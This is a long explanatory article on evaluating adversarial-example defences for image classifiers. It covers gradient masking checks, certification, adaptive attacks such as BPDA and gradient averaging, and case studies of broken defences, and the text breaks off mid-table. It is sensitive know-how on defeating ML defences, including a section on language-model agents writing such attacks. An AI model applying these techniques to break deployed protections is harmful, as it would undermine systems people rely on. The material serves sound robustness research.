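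Researchers have often treated the absence of five such signs as proof that a defence doesn't mask gradients. Popovic and colleagues showed with a counterexample that a defence can mask gradients without showing any of them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that checklists mostly give yes-or-no answers and don't explain what has happened to the loss surface. It proposes several graded measures that take little computation.

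### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included these signs in a longer checklist with three groups. The severe flaws include omitting a threat model, an attack adapted to the defence, or a curve of accuracy against budget. The common pitfalls include leaving out gradient-free attacks and not checking that the attack has converged. The last group covers tests that suit only some defences, such as trying random noise and proving robustness mathematically.

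In one test from the last group, the evaluator removes the components that are supposed to provide robustness and attacks what is left. This is especially useful when a new method changes several things at once. If the remaining network still looks robust, something incidental is probably blocking the attack. For an auxiliary task, the evaluator keeps the architecture and training schedule but sets the task's weight λ to zero. Carlini and colleagues also advise trying any new attack on a defence that researchers have already broken, since it is easy to design an attack that never works.

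Carlini and colleagues describe their 2019 checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Useless defences could probably pass every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated part of this work in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Their program examines the path of a gradient attack and computes six indicators of failure, each with a suggested fix.

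| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the image is zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace the faulty step with a differentiable approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
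| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the substitute model but not the target | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

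They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and repaired the attacks. The table shows robust accuracy, with two versions of Auto-PGD for comparison.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
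| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original attack triggered at least one indicator, while two sound evaluations, of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, triggered none. Nobody had previously broken deep neural rejection, a defence that several members of the same team had helped develop. Its original evaluation used PGD without the sign function, so the steps were often too small to make progress.

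Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had already shown their evaluations to be wrong, and they set the thresholds on the same models. For unstable predictions, at least, the measurements fall well to either side of the threshold. The average change in the loss was 41% for k-winners-take-all and 100% for random transformations, but about 2% or less in the two sound evaluations.

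The unconstrained-failure indicator may raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues separately tested six published robust models. The indicator triggered for all six, on two to ten of the ten images per model, and the team called all these evaluations unreliable. But an attack with no limit on perturbation size can get stuck far from the original image, in a place that an attack limited to 8/255 would never reach. The team did not show that a repaired attack lowers the accuracy of any of the six models.

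The indicators can also miss masking. Suppose the loss is smooth and has two peaks within the perturbation budget, and only the higher peak gives an adversarial example. An attack can converge on the lower peak and miss that example. The indicators may not trigger, because the gradient exists, the loss is stable, the attack converges, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds. Pintor and colleagues likewise warn that a more powerful attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers.

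### First-order stationarity and loss-surface plots

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how well an attack has converged on a single image. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) introduced it for monitoring the attacks used in training. Under an L∞ budget, its value after *k* steps is

$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle .$$

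Here $x^0$ is the original image and *g* is the gradient of the loss at the current image $x^k$. The first term is the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The second multiplies each pixel value's change so far by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. The first term minus the second is how much further the loss could rise within the budget, according to a linear approximation.

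Suppose an image has only two values, the budget is 8 and the gradient is (3, −1). If the attack has changed the values by +8 and −8, FOSC is 8 × 4 − (24 + 8) = 0, so the linear approximation offers no further gain. If it has changed them by +8 and 0, FOSC is 32 − 24 = 8, because the attack could still lower the second value.

FOSC is also zero whenever the gradient is zero, so a network whose gradients have rounded to zero gets a perfect convergence score even though the attack has not moved. It can be zero at a local maximum where the loss is low, too. High values are hard to compare between models, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies FOSC by ten without changing the path of an attack that uses only the gradient's sign.

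Li and colleagues treat a high FOSC as a sign of a rugged loss surface. They support this by proving that, for an input with a single value, if the attack takes enough steps to reach the edge of the budget but ends with a positive FOSC, the gradient must have changed sign along the way. But in a real image with 3,072 values, a few components of the gradient could change sign and make FOSC positive while the gradient as a whole kept almost the same direction.

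A loss-surface plot shows ruggedness more directly. The evaluator chooses two directions, often including the one the attack took, and computes the loss at a grid of points around the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used such plots on a defence that processes each image randomly before classifying it, and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a significant local optimum where an attack could get stuck, so randomness was only part of the problem. Each plot covers only two of thousands of dimensions, usually for one image. A network with zero gradients also produces a smooth plot, so smoothness doesn't rule out gradient masking.

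Durgule's 2026 study of PGD paths shows why smoothness does not measure robustness. Its two adversarially trained networks had L∞ training budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range. The last column gives the average cosine similarity of successive gradients at the start of the attack, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Gradient similarity |
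|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.20 |

A check that treated changing gradients as a sign of masking would have flagged the more robust network.

Durgule contrasts the two networks' similar loss curves, which ended at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, with a 60-point difference in robust accuracy. This comparison is misleading because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where robust accuracy differed by only 2.3 points, while the 60-point difference is at a budget of 0.2. The step at which each image first fails is a better guide, partly because it also counts the images that survive to the end, which is nearly the same as measuring robust accuracy. Durgule did not include a network with known masking, so the study doesn't test how well any of these measures detects it.

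### Screening with Auto-ART

Talluri's Auto-ART, a 2026 testing program, tries to detect masking before running any long attacks. Its main signals are the size of the gradients, a gap of more than 15 points between white-box and black-box results, and sensitivity to noise. The full screening system detected masking in 11 of the 12 set-ups known to have it (92%). The rate fell to 67% without the gradient measure and to 83% without the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks.

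Talluri chose the gradient measure's threshold to reach at least 92% on these same 12 set-ups, so the figure doesn't show how well the program would do on new ones. Talluri also gives no false-alarm rate for models known to be free of masking.

The gradient measure is also flawed. Talluri calls it FOSC, but it is the average L2 norm of the gradient and does not account for how far the attack has moved. The program treats values above 0.1 as a sign of masking, so a saturated network with zero gradients would pass, while an ordinary fragile network with steep gradients could fail.

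On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the measure flagged two, with values of 0.11 and 0.14. The model with the value of 0.14 was the network that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with single-step attacks. These two models also had the lowest robust accuracy of the ten under AutoAttack, and Talluri offers no separate proof that either masks its gradients, so the measure may just be detecting lower robustness. Computing the measure took about three seconds on the largest network, compared with about 90 minutes for AutoAttack, so it could help evaluators decide which models to examine first.

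### Steady accuracy from 10 to 500 steps

Papers on new defences often plot accuracy against the number of attack steps and treat a flat curve as evidence that the defence does not mask gradients. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this check in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* to test HICAT, a form of adversarial training with two extra loss terms meant to stop a network relying on misleading backgrounds. They ran several attacks for 10 to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 and took HICAT's stable accuracy as a sign that it does more than obstruct the attacker's search.

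The test makes it unlikely that these attacks failed only because they stopped too early. They may still have been stuck at low peaks, or at zero gradients like those of the level-set network, where extra steps don't help.

HICAT's results show how little a flat curve establishes. Accuracy was 61.9% after ten steps of PGD and 61.1% after 50, but 54.6% under AutoAttack. Changing the attacks lowered accuracy about nine times as much as adding 40 steps. Seven rival methods lost between 3.8 and 6.8 points when the attack changed from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack, so HICAT's loss of about 6.6 points is high but not abnormal. HICAT led DHAT, the team's earlier method, by 1.2 points under PGD and 1.5 under AutoAttack, and the AutoAttack comparison is much better evidence for the gain than the flat curve is.

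Another result from Luo and colleagues looks like a sign of gradient masking, but someone should repeat the test before drawing conclusions from it. Images made with 50-step PGD on a different network reduced HICAT's accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 61.1% for 50-step PGD on HICAT itself. Several rival methods show the same pattern, and the scores of two of them differ by exactly 1.80 points under all six transferred attacks. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce the same difference six times.

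### Certified lower bounds

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness, also called a certificate, succeeds. Masked gradients cannot inflate it, because the proof covers every allowed change to the image and doesn't depend on a search for an adversarial example.

Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where the attacker can move *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The method passes such ranges through every layer and certifies the image if the correct logit stays above all the others in the worst case.

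The ranges are often too wide. If a later unit subtracts *a* from itself, the true answer is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the proof fails even for robust images. More advanced methods track some of the dependencies between values but require more computation. Auto-ART uses one of them, alpha-CROWN, for networks with fewer than a million parameters.

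Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size by building a new classifier around them. Talluri credits the method to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

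$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25 and *p* at 97.7%, *R* is 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

The program estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee is statistical. Auto-ART offers 100 or 1,000 copies and error rates of 0.1% or 1%. At the stricter rate, 100 identical answers establish only that *p* is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.375. With 1,000 identical answers, the radius is about 0.62. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also much weaker against L∞ attacks, because the usual L2 budget excludes many changes that the L∞ budget allows.

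Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate's proof covers only the images tested, not new ones. The verification software can also be wrong. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a 2025 benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

For a fixed set of test images, correct certificates and attacks together enclose the true robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best attack}.$$

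If a program certifies 400 of 1,000 images as robust, and the model gets another 350 wrong, either unaltered or under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%. The other 250 images are undecided. A better attack or proof can narrow the range.

The range is still wide for the most robust networks. Networks like the CIFAR-10 leader in Bunzel's survey have tens of millions of parameters or more, far above Auto-ART's limit for bound propagation. Without a certificate, the proven lower bound is zero, so the leader's range is about 75 points wide. Networks designed for certification have higher lower bounds, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had far greater estimated robustness.

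To prove that one model is more robust than another on the same images, an evaluator must show that the first model's certified accuracy exceeds the second's accuracy under attack. For large networks, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is too wide for certificates to confirm a gain of a few points.

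## How is an attack adapted to a particular defence?

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after studying the defence under test. AutoAttack can't replace an adaptive attack, because its four attacks are public and fixed, so a designer can build a fragile classifier that stops all four. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, state informally that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that prevents it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the defences they studied. On two of these it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

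### From the parts of a defence to an attack

The evaluator first traces how the defence processes an image, from input to final answer. A defence may shrink the image, add noise, run several networks and combine their votes, but usually only one or two of these steps obstruct the attack. Tramèr and colleagues often learned more from a defence's code than from the theory in its paper. In one complicated defence, the score for each category was a sum of four terms. They compared the terms across categories, found that only one varied much, and ran PGD on that term alone, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

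Once the evaluator knows which part of the defence obstructs the attack, they can remove that part from the gradient computation, replace it with something smoother, or use an attack that it does not obstruct. The finished adversarial examples must still fool the complete defence.

The loss also has to track what the attacker wants. One of the 13 defences in the study trains a separate detector for each category and predicts the category whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong categories. Suppose the correct category scores 3 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. An attack that adds 5 to all three scores raises the loss from 1 to 6 without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the gap between the score of a chosen wrong category and the highest score among the other categories, trying each wrong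 category in turn. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

It is best to begin with plain PGD and complicate it only if it fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug. After each change, the evaluator checks that the loss is rising and that accuracy on the real defence is falling.

### Approximating the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, deals with steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function *g*, such as rounding or denoising, and then classifies the result with a network *f*. The attacker runs the true defence forwards. When computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that *g* did nothing:

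$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient of the network at the processed image, and the attacker applies it to the unprocessed one.

For example, the defence described earlier rounds colour values to multiples of 16, so a value of 100 becomes 96. The true gradient is zero, so PGD never changes the value. With BPDA, the attacker computes the network's gradient at 96. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises the original value in steps of 2, from 100 to 102, 104 and 106. The first two steps leave the rounded value at 96, but the third takes it to 112, so a permitted change of 6 in the original value changes the network's input by 16.

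The replacement should be used only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues tried replacing the awkward step in both directions, which amounts to attacking a different classifier. That attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. Because each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack that uses exact gradients.

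Ignoring *g* makes sense only if its output resembles its input. Otherwise the attacker needs a better approximation, such as a small network trained to imitate *g*. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on steps that are almost differentiable.

Some defences clean an image in a long loop whose gradient exists but vanishes or explodes. For these, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable. The attacker chooses a differentiable function *h* whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, writes the image as *h*(*z*), and searches over *z*. The attacker can then compute the gradient through *h* instead of the loop.

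### Averaging over a defence's randomness

If a defence makes random choices *r*, each run gives a different gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients of *n* runs before each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

Suppose that the true average gradient has size 0.1 for every colour value, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging *n* gradients divides the noise by the square root of *n*. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so its progress depends on how often they are right. If the loss is roughly linear, each wrong sign cancels a right one. The last column gives the resulting rise in the loss as a share of the largest possible rise.

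| Runs averaged | Noise in the average | Correct signs | Share of the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 74% | 47% |
| 40 | 0.08 | 90% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% | 95% |

A single run contains some information about the direction, but most of each step is wasted. Averaging takes more computation, since 100 steps with 100 runs each require 10,000 gradient computations per image.

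The amount of averaging needed depends on the defence. Athalye and colleagues got useful gradients by averaging ten runs per step against a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step.

The attack on ME-Net, one of the 13 defences in the 2020 study, needed both BPDA and gradient averaging. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. With BPDA alone, 200 steps of PGD left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what ME-Net's designers had reported. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced accuracy to 15%. The designers had used random restarts, which help little when every run follows equally noisy gradients.

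The averaging also has to happen inside the attack. Mixup inference, another of the 13, blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers averaged the perturbations from several separate attacks and reported about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of PGD, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5% accuracy, so the blending added almost no robustness.

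A randomised classifier also complicates scoring, because it may occasionally misclassify even a clean image. Athalye and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The method that switches off parts of a network still had less than 10% accuracy under this rule.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this had made reported robustness reliable, Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. Every one was weaker than its paper had reported. Twelve of the 13 teams replied and confirmed the results.

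The table shows five of the defences on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255 for all of them except the diverse ensemble, where it is only 0.01.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |

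The attacks needed no new techniques. For the diverse ensemble, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different attack then brought it to zero. Attacking the k-winners-take-all network took far more computation. The network's output jumps so often that a gradient is valid only extremely close to the image, so at each of 100 steps the attack averaged the gradients of 20,000 randomly shifted copies, or two million gradients per image in total. This attack found errors that AutoAttack had missed.

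When the team attacked ME-Net's network without its preprocessing, they could not get accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged images had apparently produced a little real robustness. But when ME-Net was added to adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

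The attack that broke the error-correcting codes defence illustrates the whole method. The defence gives each category a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. To classify an image, it picks the category whose codeword best matches the networks' predictions.

1. **Noticing a problem.** The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of half the pixel range. That is impossible, since the attacker can turn every image grey. The designers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same accuracy curve. They argued that accuracy dropped quickly to near zero as the budget grew, and took this as evidence against gradient masking.
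2. **Finding the cause.** The code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm for the loss. This chain is numerically fragile. A raw output of 20, for instance, becomes 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, and the computed slope of the sigmoid is then zero.
3. **Bypassing it.** Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm from the computation and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy fell from 57% to below 20%.
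4. **Pushing further.** They targeted each of the nine wrong categories from five random starts, with 100 steps per run, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. Accuracy fell below 5%.

The last step takes 4,500 gradient computations per image, but most of the drop had already come from deleting two unnecessary operations.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest resulting score for each category.

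Two results gave reason to take the defence seriously. It did well against AutoAttack, and when its designers started from a blank image and changed it to maximise the score for "cat", cat-like shapes appeared. Adversarially trained networks often have such interpretable gradients.

To test the original attack, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. The team then built a stronger attack in stages, each adding to the one before. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

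| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from bypassing CrossMax. The team replaced it with a simple average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. Transfer attacks are usually weak, but here the two models share all their weights and differ only in how they combine scores.

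The evaluation used 100 images, so the final figures have a margin of error of about six points, which is small next to the 50-point fall on CIFAR-10. More importantly, the re-evaluation doesn't cover Fort and Lakshminarayanan's larger models, some of them adversarially trained, because these had not been released. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher accuracy for those models.

Attack code can also contain errors. In an earlier version of the re-evaluation, each stage of the attack applied the limit to its change from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be several times the limit. Fort found the error, and the corrected version saves the finished images to disk and uses a separate program to test them against the original defence. Any evaluator can easily do the same.

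### Purification with diffusion models

Purification defences try to clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Many use a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, while others adjust the image to lower a self-supervised loss. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack fails against diffusion purification because gradients vanish or explode over the many steps, storing the intermediate results takes too much memory, and the process is very random. *DiffAttack* saves memory by handling the steps in segments, and adds a loss term that tries to disrupt the reconstruction of the image.

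Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of these defences to inaccurate gradients and to an evaluation that purifies each adversarial example only once. An attacker can submit the same image again and get a different random purification. If an image fools the defence 30% of the time, a single trial will probably record a failed attack, but five submissions have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Correcting both problems produced the collapse in robustness mentioned earlier. Kassis and colleagues also prove that a gradient attack mainly steers the diffusion model, which then produces images that suit the attacker. This undermines the idea that purification makes an image resemble a natural photograph again.

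*TARO* (2026) reports results for a version of the DiffBreak attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a denoiser has trouble removing. The attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. It limits changes by perceived similarity and not by an L∞ or L2 budget, so this result doesn't refute claims made under those budgets. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier that was substantially more robust, but the test covered only 64 images, averaged over three trials, and no one trying to break the purifier had designed the attack for it.

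Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that different random purifications can require conflicting changes to the image, so the average gradient may not work well against any of them. Their attack instead concentrates on the purifications that are vulnerable.

### Purification by compression

Image compression is a way to clean an image with less computation. The defence compresses the image and then restores it, which is intended to remove the adversarial change. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several such defences on ImageNet and found that the hardest to attack were those with high realism, meaning their restored images look like natural photographs. These models generate plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to replace what compression removed.

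The table shows results for a ResNet-50 attacked at 4/255 with ten steps. Hyperprior is a learned compression model trained to keep its output close to the original image, and HiFiC is a comparable model trained for realism. CRDR has an adjustable level of realism.

| Compression | Clean accuracy | True gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
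| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. It seemed perfectly robust when attacked with its true gradients, and replacing them with random numbers made no difference to the result. When the attack instead used gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 1%. For the CRDR models, the true gradients worked better than either form of BPDA.

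The high-realism figure of 35.9% is still far too generous, because ten steps were not enough. On 5,000 images, the same attack left these accuracies at 4/255:

| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Realism still gives an advantage under the longer attack, and this isn't just a result of better clean accuracy. The high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version kept 17%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides genuine robustness. They point out that accuracy falls to nearly zero at large budgets and that the loss surface is no more rugged at high realism than at low.

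Neither observation rules out gradient masking. A model can fail at large budgets and still mask its gradients at small ones, and the loss around both CRDR versions varied about six times as much as around the bare classifier. The evaluation also used cross-entropy for every attack on the classifier's answer, although other losses had made a large difference in earlier re-evaluations. The 19.2% is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack could well lower it.

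It is also modest. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 in Reznik and colleagues' tests kept 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, all 11 lost accuracy.

### Attacks written by language models

Adapting an attack has traditionally taken an expert's time, and for many defences no expert did it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. An agent (a language model that can run code and react to the results) receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images, with the changes kept within a standard limit.

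The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. In the paper's first version, Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. The final version gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
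| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Results on the exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can break real defences.

The first version tracked where agents got stuck by splitting the work into four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it successfully with FGSM, and attacking it successfully with PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real defences, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, so it failed to get 20 of them running. The agent never found the remedy when gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction. Giving agents the paper as well as the code did not help. Readers can check what an agent tried on a given defence in the public logs,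 *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*.

The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so 37% probably understates what an agent can do now. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, and gave AutoAttack as their example. An agent differs in that it can write a new attack for each defence, though in 2025 it still failed against most of the real defences.

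Designers of a defence can therefore no longer use the effort involved as an excuse for skipping adaptive attacks. They can run several agents before publishing, and should expect readers to do the same afterwards. Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking the images, but an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Designers who want a failed attack to count as evidence for their defence need to supply code that runs on current software, with a working gradient wherever one exists.

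## Does learning several vision tasks at once make a model harder to attack?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that deep networks are fragile partly because people train them on too few tasks. They gave a theorem about attacks on several tasks at once and ran experiments in which the attacker targeted either one task or several. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim on 935 models and got much less favourable results.

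Both studies use dense prediction tasks, in which the network makes a prediction for each pixel instead of giving the whole image one label. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a category such as road or pavement, depth estimation predicts how far the surface shown there is from the camera, and surface normal estimation predicts which way that surface faces.

### The 1/√M result

Mao and colleagues define a network's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over the images. For a very small L2 budget, this is approximately the budget times the length of the loss gradient, so a network with a shorter gradient is less vulnerable.

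Suppose a network performs *M* tasks and the attacker tries to raise the average of their losses. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of task *i*'s loss with respect to the image. The gradient of the average loss is $G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i$, and its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|G\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<i}\mathbb{E}[g_i\cdot g_j]\Big).$$

The theorem assumes that every task's gradient has mean zero and the same expected squared length, σ². If the gradients are also independent, the products in the second sum average zero. The first sum is then *M*σ², so the whole expression is σ²/*M* and the joint gradient's typical length is σ/√*M*. Vulnerability to the joint attack therefore falls as 1/√*M*, because a change that damages one task has no systematic effect on the others.

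The full theorem allows for correlated tasks. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, each of the *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs contributes ρσ² to the second sum, and

$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

| Number of tasks | Independent tasks | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 |

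Learning four independent tasks halves the model's vulnerability, but if the tasks' gradients have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of tasks would reduce it by less than a third. Vision tasks that use the same image and the same layers are likely to have correlated gradients.

The assumptions are also doubtful. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that the model has converged, but convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the weights close to zero, not the gradient with respect to the image. The tasks are also unlikely to have gradients of equal length when one uses a cross-entropy loss and another measures distances. In their test, the joint gradient became shorter as they added tasks, except when they added depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the large range of depth estimation's outputs.

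### An attacker who wants only one task to fail

The theorem covers attacks on the averaged loss and doesn't predict what happens when an attacker targets one task. Suppose four tasks, one of them segmentation, have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other. The averaged gradient has length 0.5, and a small joint attack of size ε raises each task's loss by 0.5ε. An attacker who targets only segmentation can follow that task's gradient and raise its loss by ε with an attack of the same size, just as if the other three tasks did not exist.

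Learning more tasks can protect against an attacker who targets only segmentation, but only if training changes the shared layers so that the segmentation gradient itself gets smaller. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a single-task attack damages its target more than a joint attack, and they test it separately. The threat is realistic. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that change pixel values by only one or two levels and badly damage performance on a chosen task, while performance on the others stays the same or improves.

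### Gains on street scenes and indoor scenes

Mao and colleagues trained one set of networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of city street photographs, and attacked one task at a time with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores after 100 steps of Houdini, an attack designed to lower this measure directly. Each auxiliary task shown is the one that gave the best result.

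| Training | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
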